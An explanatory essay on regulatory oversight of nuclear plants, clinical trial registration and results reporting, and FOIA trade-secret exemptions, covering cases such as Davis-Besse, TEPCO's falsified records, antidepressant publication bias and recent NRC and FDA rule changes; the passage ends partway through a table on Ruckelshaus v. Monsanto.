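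Less than a week later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a similar Babcock & Wilcox reactor was running at nearly full power. The operators misread the same kind of gauge and cut back the emergency pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

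The owner of Davis-Besse had reported the 1977 event to the NRC. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island found that the NRC collected a huge amount of information about operating plants but had no systematic way of searching it for signs of wider problems. The NRC had the report, the expertise and the legal power to act on it, but nobody had the job of turning one plant's mistake into instructions for the others.

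### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The companies that owned nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO analyses event reports and sends every plant the important lessons, along with recommendations. On their next visit, its inspectors check whether the plant has followed the recommendations.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team of about 20 people, including staff borrowed from other power companies, to each plant for around two weeks roughly every two years. The team watches people work and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how it reveals them at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, where an executive whose plant did badly has to face the others.

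Rees took his title from the idea that an accident at any plant could ruin the whole industry. Under US law, every reactor owner might have to pay up to about $166 million per reactor towards the damage from a serious accident, even one at another company's plant. The industry's shared insurer also considers INPO grades when it sets premiums. Owners therefore have a reason to care about each other's safety that shareholders in most industries lack.

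Peer pressure can still be slow. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Rees concluded that INPO needed the NRC's backing, because a company that ignored its peers would still have to obey an order to shut down.

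Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with INPO's visitors, but it also prevents the public from checking whether INPO rates its members too leniently. A campaign group fought a long lawsuit over access to INPO's reports.

During INPO's first two decades, unplanned automatic shutdowns at US plants fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. It's hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every US nuclear operator joined, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Operators also had a financial incentive to prevent unplanned shutdowns.

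### Davis-Besse in 2002: a hole in the reactor lid

Water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which can corrode steel if it leaks. The NRC had warned operators about this in 1988, and Davis-Besse had a programme to deal with it, so this time the plant's operator knew about the risk.

In August 2001, the NRC asked operators how well they had checked the metal tubes that pass through their reactor lids, after inspectors found cracks in these tubes at some plants. It wanted the plants at greatest risk to inspect theirs again by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait until its planned shutdown the following spring. It gave the NRC a misleading account of its earlier inspections, which made them sound better than they were. Thick deposits of boric acid had hidden parts of the lid.

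NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held in the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly, and the emergency systems would have had to protect the core.

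The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy heavily influenced the decision to let the plant keep running. Resident inspectors had also seen warning signs. For example, rust kept clogging the filters on radiation monitors inside the plant, but the inspectors didn't realise what this meant. Davis-Besse's public ratings were green until the hole was found, and INPO's visits hadn't uncovered it either.

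The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy far more than either the $5.45 million NRC fine or the $28 million it later paid to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two people of misleading the NRC.

In 2001 the NRC relied on the company's description of the lid, even though it had staff stationed at the plant and the right to demand photographs and videos, some of which clearly showed the deposits.

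### TEPCO's false inspection records

In August 2002, the Japanese government revealed that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) might have falsified safety records at its nuclear plants in 29 cases, going back to the late 1980s. Many of the cases involved cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

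Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric, reported the false records to the government in July 2000. Officials took two years to make the matter public and meanwhile gave TEPCO information that identified him. The nuclear safety agency belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Japan's rules also encouraged operators to hide cracks. The rules set no clear standard for how much wear was acceptable in an older plant, so operators feared that reporting even a harmless crack could mean a long shutdown. Japan introduced one in 2003. Operators are more likely to report a small fault if they know the regulator will treat it as small. In the United States, the NRC usually doesn't fine operators for minor violations that they find and fix themselves.

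Problems with TEPCO's reporting continued after the scandal. In 2007, the company admitted to nearly 200 more cases of false data between 1977 and 2002. In 2008, its engineers estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, far above the plant's defences. TEPCO gave that figure to the safety agency on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about that height caused three reactors to melt down.

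### Are reactors getting safer?

Core damage is too rare to use as a yearly measure of safety, so the NRC also counts "precursors", which are events or faults that had at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of leading to core damage. The most serious group starts at 1 in 1,000, and NRC analysts put the Davis-Besse hole at about 6 in 1,000. They had found no later event in that group by the early 2020s, when their reports showed that the overall number of precursors had fallen over the previous decade.

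This is encouraging, but the count of precursors depends heavily on what operators report and inspectors find. In 2001, acid had already eaten deep into the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, but the damage wasn't in the count because nobody had reported it. A fall in precursors could therefore mean safer plants or less detection. The drop in unplanned shutdowns is easier to trust because a company can hardly hide that its reactor has stopped producing electricity.

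Records of violations have the same weakness. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported that the NRC found 12,170 safety violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, or about 2,000 a year. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to study how much such figures depend on the inspector.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plant A has 10 violations and its inspector finds 80% of them. Plant B has 20, but its inspector finds only 30%. The records show

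- Plant A: 10 × 0.8 = 8 violations
- Plant B: 20 × 0.3 = 6 violations

and the worse plant looks better. If the inspectors swap places, the first will find 16 violations at Plant B and the second will find 3 at Plant A. It then becomes clear that Plant B has twice as many violations and that the first inspector finds far more of them. The swap doesn't show how many violations both inspectors miss. For that, it helps to know whether a later inspection turned up a problem that was already there. Feinstein's statistical models allowed for missed violations and for violations that lasted from one inspection to the next.

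One study found that detection rates varied considerably between inspectors. Its data predate the current inspection system, so they can't show how large the differences are today. They do suggest that the NRC should rotate inspectors and be careful about ranking plants by their violations.

Managers can also affect what inspectors record. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) cites a 1993 report by the NRC's inspector general in which inspectors said they had been under pressure not to find violations. POGO is a campaign group and chose its examples to criticise the NRC, but this one comes from the agency's own inspector general. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC took 73 of its more serious enforcement actions in 2024 and 71 in 2025. These counts also depend on what inspectors record, so they are weak evidence of whether plants became safer.

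### Is licensing too slow and expensive?

NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, submitted an application of about 12,000 pages in December 2016. The NRC finished its technical review in 2020 and certified the design in January 2023. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million on the design and the application. Applicants also pay for the NRC's time, at roughly $300 an hour for most of them, so every question adds to their fees as well as their work.

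A long review costs a company most when it has already borrowed the money to build. A company that owes $10 billion at 7% interest pays $700 million a year while its finished plant waits for permission to operate. This is why choosing a combined licence matters.

Some critics also doubt that adding requirements always makes a plant safer. Nichols and Wildavsky argue in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new safety device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create new dangers. The steam generators at San Onofre show how hard it can be to predict the effects of new equipment, although Edison installed them to replace worn ones, not because the NRC required them.

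The NRC has long replied that reviews take longer when companies submit unfinished designs or incomplete applications, as Oklo did. It also points to recent improvement. It finished the safety review for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled.

Licensing explains only part of the cost of American reactors. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got their licences about four years after the company applied, but the second began commercial operation 12 years after that. The NRC is partly responsible for the construction delays, because the company needed its approval for many design changes. The agency now accepts that some of those changes "may not have been important to safety", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

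### The rules in late 2026

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to avoid unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy and to charge developers of advanced reactors lower fees. In May 2025, President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. He also ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, by 23 November 2026 (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*).

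The NRC has missed that deadline for much of the work. On 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 15 of the order's rules with final dates in 2027.

| Change | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Optional licensing route for new designs (Part 53) | Final since March |
| More flexible mandatory hearings | In force since 15 May |
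| Reuse of data from federal test reactors | Final since October |
| Faster contested hearings | Final; applies to cases announced from 3 December |
| Smaller role for the advisory committee | Due to take effect on 1 February 2027 |
| Broad licensing overhaul | Proposed in July; final rule planned for February 2027 |
| New event and defect reporting rules | Proposed in September; final rule planned for March 2027 |

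Part 53 gives companies more freedom to choose how to show that a design is safe, but it also requires more of their risk calculations. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that these calculations are central under Part 53 but mostly play a supporting role under the older rules. An applicant must estimate the risks from equipment failures, outside hazards and new fuels, and use the results to decide which parts of the plant need the strictest treatment.

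The rule on federal test reactors lets companies reuse data from projects that the Department of Energy or the military has already approved. Opponents worry that some of the data could be classified and that those departments accept different risks. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the NRC says it will still review each application independently. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety. This approach seems reasonable if the NRC can see the original data and has enough staff to study it.

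Staffing may be the harder problem. FedScoop reports that the NRC is losing staff faster than usual and that the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows".

Other changes reduce outside checks. The advisory committee will no longer automatically review applications to extend a plant's licence, and it will lose its right to an answer within 90 days when it proposes new rules. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that these changes will take effect unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The NRC says they will let the committee focus on new and important safety questions. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC's staff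 will also stop producing a file of documents for contested hearings, so objectors may have to find more of the evidence themselves.

The NRC's commissioners have also approved the biggest changes to the inspection system since 2000. According to Morgan Lewis, the changes cut resources at existing large reactors by about 38% for safety inspections and 50% for security inspections. Plants have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than they did in the 1980s, so some inspections may no longer be worth the time. But a good record was also a reason to trust Davis-Besse in 2001, and inspectors missed the corrosion there even before these cuts. I think cutting inspections is riskier than the licensing changes because it makes a company's reports harder to verify.

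The September proposal would change which non-emergency events operators must report, clarify the rules on defects and reduce routine paperwork, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). NRC Chairman Ho Nieh says the changes would keep strong safety margins. Some reports probably waste engineers' time, but it is hard to decide which ones to drop. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse, for example, hurt nobody and could easily have looked unimportant.

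## Drug trials: registration and reporting of results

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Like the nuclear regulator, it can demand an applicant's evidence before giving approval. Doctors rely much more on medical journals than on this evidence, and until the 2000s companies and researchers could largely choose which trials to publish. Published trials could therefore make a drug look far better than the evidence in the FDA's files did.

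Governments and journal editors have tried to close that gap with two requirements. Trial registration means entering a trial and its planned outcomes in a public registry before or near the trial's start. Results reporting means posting the findings in a public registry by a deadline, whatever they show.

### How honest trials can give a false picture

Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers test it in 20 separate trials. They usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that striking less than 5% of the time. Half of these flukes favour the drug, so each trial has a 2.5% chance of making it look effective. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

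1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, or 40%.

If a company runs 20 trials of a drug and publishes only the one with a positive result, it misleads doctors who read it, even though nobody has falsified any data. Someone who could see all 20 trials would recognise the result as a fluke. Researchers call this problem publication bias.

The same thing can happen inside a single trial. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, the chance that at least one looks favourable is about 22%. They can then present that outcome as the one they had planned to study, which is known as outcome switching. A registry helps with both problems because it shows which trials began and what each was meant to measure.

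### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

A company that wants approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its main trials, including those that failed. The FDA also sees each trial's plan before the trial starts, so the company can't easily hide the trial or change its main outcome later. In 2008, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues used these files to compare the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published about them.

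| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as a success despite the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or doubtful | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) looked successful. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 (51%) did.

The missing trials also made the drugs look stronger. Turner's team measured each drug's benefit over a placebo as a fraction of the normal spread in patients' depression scores. The average benefit was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, using the FDA's data reduced the estimated benefit by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41% for nefazodone, so a doctor who compared the two drugs using published trials could have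 picked the wrong one.

When Turner's team combined the trials for each of the 12 drugs, every drug still beat a placebo. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, was more sceptical and asked whether a thousand trials had built a "myth". The FDA's data don't settle that question, because people disagree about how large a benefit must be to matter to a patient.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier analysis with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of these trials negative, and journals accurately reported seven of the 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The researchers classified the older trials slightly differently in this update.) Journals exaggerated the average benefit by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older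 drugs, and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

Most of the remaining problem came from one drug, vilazodone. A doctor searching the journals would have found its two successful trials and none of its five failures. Registration also seems to have mattered. Six of the 15 negative trials never appeared in a journal, and the researchers' list of trials gives no registry number for any of those six. All eight negative trials with a registry number reached a journal, although the company combined two of them into a single favourable article.

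With only four drugs, one company's decisions can change these percentages a lot. Turner and colleagues also point out that antidepressant makers had faced lawsuits and bad publicity, so they might have become more open without any new rules.

### The paroxetine lawsuit and the journals' rule

Congress first required a public register of trials in 1997, mainly so that people with serious or life-threatening diseases could find trials to join. The register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. The 1997 law didn't require companies to report results, and it set no specific penalty for those that failed to register their trials.

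In June 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud over its antidepressant paroxetine. He said the company had run at least five trials in children and teenagers but published only one. The results suggested that the drug didn't help teenagers and increased suicidal thoughts. GlaxoSmithKline settled that August without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

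The following month, the editors of leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. Trials that began enrolling patients from July 2005 had to be registered before the first patient joined, and trials already under way had to be registered by 13 September 2005.

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), who worked on the register, measured the response in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*. The number of registered trials rose 73% in those five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. The share of company entries that gave a vague description instead of the treatment's name fell from 10% to 2%.

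The editors' rule was very probably the main cause of the jump, since the rise came around their deadline and the law hadn't changed. But part of the jump came from older trials being registered late, and the paroxetine case had also made companies nervous.

### What researchers must report, and when

In 2007, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), which extended registration to most drug and device trials after the earliest stage and required reporting of results for the first time. A detailed rule that took effect in January 2017 extended results reporting to trials of products the FDA hasn't approved. This matters because a company may abandon a drug after a bad result and never seek approval.

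| Source of the duty | What is due | Deadline | Possible consequence of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' policy | Registration | Before the first patient enrols | Journal refuses the article |
| US law | Registration | 21 days after the first patient enrols | Fines, loss of federal grants or prosecution |
| US law | Results | One year after the last measurement of the main outcome | The same |
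| EU law | Registration | Before the trial starts | Penalties set by each country |
| EU law | Results | Usually one year after the trial ends | The same |

A US registration entry lists the trial's purpose, treatments, design, planned size and outcomes. For each outcome, researchers should say what they will measure and when. Listing an outcome only as "depression" would be too vague, because they could later choose whichever questionnaire and date gave the best result.

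The results entry gives the number of people who started and finished the trial, the findings for each main and secondary outcome, and the harms to patients. Researchers must also post the trial's full plan. Staff at the National Library of Medicine, which runs the register, check entries for gaps and obvious errors, but they don't see the patients' records and can't confirm the figures are true.

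The rule the US government released in 2016 leaves out first-stage drug trials, small early tests of devices, and trials of treatments such as psychotherapy, though Scientific American's *US Toughens Rules for Clinical-Trial Transparency* reported at the time that it covered all clinical trials. The register held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* says that most of them fall outside the law. Companies can also delay results for up to two years while they seek approval for a product.

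Gaps in a reporting law's coverage can matter more than violations of it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials that had no results on the US register in October 2020, more than a year after they had finished. US law clearly covered only four of them. It probably covered more, since a US court had ruled that February that the law also applied to many trials completed before 2017. Some universities may also have published their findings elsewhere.

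The EU first asked researchers to post results under guidelines that its medicines agency couldn't enforce. Its Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, makes posting results a legal duty and also requires a summary that ordinary readers can understand. Britain made registration and results reporting legal duties for drug trials in April 2026.

### How many results arrive

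Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, studied 13,327 trials that the 2007 law probably covered and that ended between 2008 and 2012. Only 13% posted results within a year of ending, and 38% had done so by September 2013.

Those figures overstate the lawbreaking, because many companies could legally delay reporting. The researchers examined a sample by hand and estimated that about 80% of company-funded trials had posted results or had a valid reason for delay. For trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, the figure was about 50%.

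The 2017 rule made deadlines easier to check. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due under the rule. Of these, 41% reported on time and 64% had reported by September 2019. Compliance hadn't improved since July 2018. Companies again did better than universities and hospitals.

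According to the newest official figure, which the FDA announced in April 2026, 29.6% of trials that were very likely covered by the law and past their deadline had no results on the register. That is lower than the 36% DeVito and colleagues found, though the two groups of trials aren't identical. The FDA's figure also doesn't measure lateness, so a company that posted its results three years late counts as having reported.

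The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, first published in Undark magazine, reports that around 20% of results are missing, based on a tracker run by researchers in Oxford. It also cites a study by Till Bruckner, a campaigner for open trial data, which found that about half of European trials miss the deadline on the EU's new register. That study hasn't been peer reviewed yet.

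Trials behind approved drugs have a much better record. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked at neurological and psychiatric drugs. All 41 trials covered by the 2007 law had posted results, most within 30 days of the drug's approval, compared with only 10% of the 101 trials the law didn't cover.

This result is encouraging, but the sample is unrepresentative. The study covers the trials that companies relied on to win approval, and Turner and colleagues note that companies often choose these after seeing which ones succeeded. Only six of the 41 trials had disappointing results. The study can't show what happens when a company gives up on a drug.

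### Large heart trials before and after registration

Registration should make false positives rarer, and one set of heart trials suggests that it did. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

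Researchers had registered their main outcome in advance in all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure of heart health. Without a registered main outcome, their researchers could have presented that benefit as the purpose of the trial.

The comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to registration. After 2000, heart patients were usually already taking drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, so a new treatment had less room to help. Scientists may also have tested their most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations. Companies' involvement made no difference to the success rate, and later researchers were no less likely to compare a drug with a placebo, which is easier to beat than another drug.

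### Switched outcomes

A registered outcome restrains researchers only if someone compares it with the published article. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) did this in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* for 323 articles published in 2008 on heart, joint and digestive diseases. Fewer than half of the trials (147) had registered a clear main outcome before they ended, despite the journals' rule. Of those 147, 31% published a different main outcome. In 19 of the 23 cases where the team could judge the effect of the change, it favoured a statistically significant result.

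Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over several weeks in 2015 and 2016. They tried to correct misreporting as it happened by writing to the journal whenever an article departed from the trial's plan without saying so. They sent letters about 58 of the 67 trials. The researchers who ran the trials had left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without declaring them, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*.

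Those totals count main and secondary outcomes equally. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of main outcomes and 55% of secondary ones. Researchers can also have a good reason to change an outcome, such as a test turning out to be unreliable, but readers need to know about the change to judge whether the researchers chose the new outcome because it looked better.

All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare such changes, but they published only 23 of the 58 letters. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published none. The editors had been willing to reject unregistered trials but were much less willing to check whether researchers had kept to what they registered.

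Results on the register don't always match those in journals. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy in 74% of large, late-stage trials published in high-impact journals. Many discrepancies may be harmless, but they are common enough that posted results still need checking.

### Why registration took hold faster than results reporting

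Researchers need journals because academics get jobs and grants by publishing, and companies use articles to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs. An editor can enforce registration with little effort by asking for the trial's registration number and rejecting the article if there isn't one.

The journals' rule also helps by requiring researchers to register a trial before the first patient joins, when nobody knows whether the drug will work. A company that might want to publish a successful trial therefore has to register the trials that turn out to fail as well.

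The threat of rejection by a journal doesn't work for results, because an editor can't reject an article that nobody submits. Reporting results also takes longer than registering a trial, about 40 hours compared with about 8 by the US government's estimate. By the time results are ready to report, the trial's staff may have moved to other jobs, and the company may have bad news that it would rather not disclose.

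Turner and colleagues say that many journals officially support the rule on trial registration but still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all.

Registration makes missing results much easier to find. Each trial on ClinicalTrials.gov has a unique number and an expected completion date, so a computer can list the trials whose results are overdue. Before the register existed, outsiders often couldn't know that an unpublished trial had taken place. Few patients will read the results tables, but researchers who combine trials to judge a treatment can now request missing results by trial number.

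The Bennett Institute's tracker at Oxford, *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists which trials covered by US law are late in reporting results and ranks their sponsors, the companies, universities and other organisations responsible for them. It was set up because the FDA wasn't publicly tracking compliance itself. It includes universities whose missed deadlines would never be reported in a newspaper, and conscientious universities can use it to see which of their trials are late.

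Reminders can increase reporting even without penalties. Europe's medicines agency had no power to punish researchers whose results were missing, but it emailed them reminders, and reporting rates then rose substantially, according to Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem*. The gains were largest in countries where national regulators also sent reminders. A British parliamentary committee was questioning universities about unreported trials at around the same time, which may explain some of the increase.

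The success of reminders suggests that many sponsors neglect to report results without meaning to hide them. Companies' better reporting record also suggests this, because a company usually stands to lose more money from a bad result than a university does. But a reminder won't persuade a company to report a failed trial it is deliberately hiding, and doctors need those results most.

### US enforcement in 2025 and 2026

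The FDA first warns the sponsor privately, in a pre-notice, and gives it a chance to post the missing results. If the sponsor doesn't post them, the FDA can issue a public notice of noncompliance. After another 30 days, it can fine the sponsor up to $10,000 a day, before adjusting for inflation. CU Anschutz's *Q & A*, which the Colorado medical campus wrote for its researchers, warns that the notice stays on the trial's public record forever, even after the sponsor fixes the problem.

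A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year would owe up to

335 × $10,000 = $3.35 million.

That would hurt a university department, but for a company it is little more than one day's sales of a drug that earns $1 billion a year.

The FDA issued its first notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices had only eight entries and showed no fines. One entry is undated, and none of the others is from 2025. The FDA called for better reporting that year in an article by George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre.

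On 30 March 2026, the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or might not have passed the library's quality check. It described the emails as an extra chance to comply before it considered further action. FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results far too often. In October, the FDA issued two more formal notices, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 25 November 2026).

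The FDA sent eight notices in a little over five years, or about 1.5 a year. If 3,000 trials are overdue, each has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of a notice in any year, and a sponsor that gets one can still avoid a fine by posting its results. Daily fines start only 30 days after the FDA sends a notice, so it could never have collected the more than $120 billion that the Oxford tracker gives as its estimate of possible fines. The estimate does reflect how long the results have been missing.

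More notices would probably help. UAEM, which campaigns for cheaper and more open medicines, says that nearly all the early notices led sponsors to comply, though this is based on only five cases. UAEM also asked the FDA to publish its pre-notices. Publicity might make sponsors respond faster, but the FDA sends pre-notices before it has decided whether anyone broke the law, so publishing them would name some sponsors that had done nothing wrong.

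The March emails avoid that problem and are much cheaper than investigating each trial. The FDA found the trials by searching the register and sent the messages automatically. Nicholas DeVito, who helped build the Oxford tracker, told Undark he had wanted the agency to do this all along, but he worries it will be a one-off. The FDA hasn't said whether it will run the search again.

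## Trade secrets in files held by regulators

The results tables on a trial register are summaries. A drug company also writes a clinical study report, the full technical account of a trial, and submits it to a medicines regulator. The report can run to thousands of pages and covers the trial's plan, its statistical methods and what happened to patients who fell seriously ill. Until about 2010, very few people outside the companies and the regulators read one.

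To judge whether a tablet is safe, a regulator needs to know exactly what is in it and how the factory makes it. A rival could use the same information to copy the tablet more cheaply. But if the regulator keeps the whole file secret, doctors and other outsiders who doubt that a drug works can't check whether officials made a mistake.

Regulators usually compromise by releasing a file with some passages blacked out. Most of the legal disputes are about what counts as confidential commercial information (business information that a regulator may or must withhold from the public) and who has to prove it.

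### What "confidential" means in US law

Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information". (Bank examination reports have a separate, broader exemption.) The Act doesn't define a trade secret, and courts have used two definitions, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*. In 1983, the federal appeals court in Washington chose the narrower one, which covers things like formulas and manufacturing processes. Safety data from trials of lens implants fell outside it, so companies usually have to argue instead that such data are confidential.

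The Act doesn't define "confidential" either. In *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group wanted the accounts of companies that ran businesses in national parks. The same appeals court ruled that information was confidential if releasing it would probably substantially harm the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* notes that appeals courts used this definition for decades.

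The Washington court made an exception in *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992). A campaign group had asked for safety reports that the nuclear industry's peer-review body, INPO, had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that they stayed private. The court held that information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company wouldn't normally publish it. The judges worried that INPO would otherwise stop sharing candid reports. But the ruling also let a regulator keep such a report secret by requesting it instead of using its power to demand it.

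In 2019, the Supreme Court abandoned the competitive harm test. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received from food stamps. Grocers said rivals could use the figures to decide where to open stores. A trial judge found that this might cause some harm, but not substantial harm. When the department decided not to appeal, a grocers' trade association took over the case, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020).

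The Supreme Court sided with the grocers because the words "substantial competitive harm" don't appear in the Act. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court did not decide whether the promise is necessary. *Exemption 4* (Pollack, Quintero and McCall, 2024) quotes the Justice Department's advice to agencies, under which a company must customarily keep the information private but a government promise isn't always required.

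The decision made a company's own habits of keeping information private much more important. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) argues that the decision has made it easier for companies to hide environmental damage, health risks and failures by the agencies that oversee them.

### The requirement to show harm

Under a 2016 change to the law, agencies may withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids its release. The change didn't apply to the newspaper's request, which was older.

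Suppose a journalist asks an agency for the number of workers who caught Covid-19 at a meat plant. Under *National Parks*, the plant would have to show how a rival could use the number, which would be difficult. Under *Argus Leader* alone, the plant could point out that it never publishes such figures. The 2016 rule also requires the agency to explain what harm releasing the number would cause.

The main appeals court decision on this rule involved Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The FDA approved the drug in 2016 despite objections from its own reviewers, and the journalist Charles Seife asked for the evidence. In *Seife v. FDA*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2022) ruled that the harm from publication must be to the company's commercial or financial interests, so embarrassment alone isn't enough. Seife lost because the court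 accepted that publication would hurt Sarepta commercially. According to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*, the harm no longer has to be substantial.

Courts have limited the exemption in other ways. In a 2023 case about the names of companies that supplied drugs for federal executions, the appeals court in Washington held that information must be commercial in itself. An agency therefore can't withhold a name just because the supplier might lose business if it were published. Agencies also need evidence to support withholding. Blutstein (2022), in *Court opinions issued Aug. 5, 2022*, describes a ruling that the Department of Agriculture had offered no admissible evidence for withholding records about meat and poultry plants early in the pandemic.

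Two weaknesses remain. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal certain business information without legal authority. If courts decide that this law covers everything in Exemption 4, agencies could argue that another law forbids release, and the harm rule would have no effect on business records. Judges also don't weigh the harm to a company against the public's interest in the file, so someone who wants to know whether a drug is dangerous has no stronger claim under Exemption 4 than a competitor does.

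### When publication takes a company's property

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided when publishing a trade secret counts as taking property. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to send the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental studies, on which it had spent more than $23.6 million. Congress had changed the law on pesticide data twice, and the Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted each study.

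| Studies submitted | What the law promised | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Notice that the agency could publish health and safety data | No |

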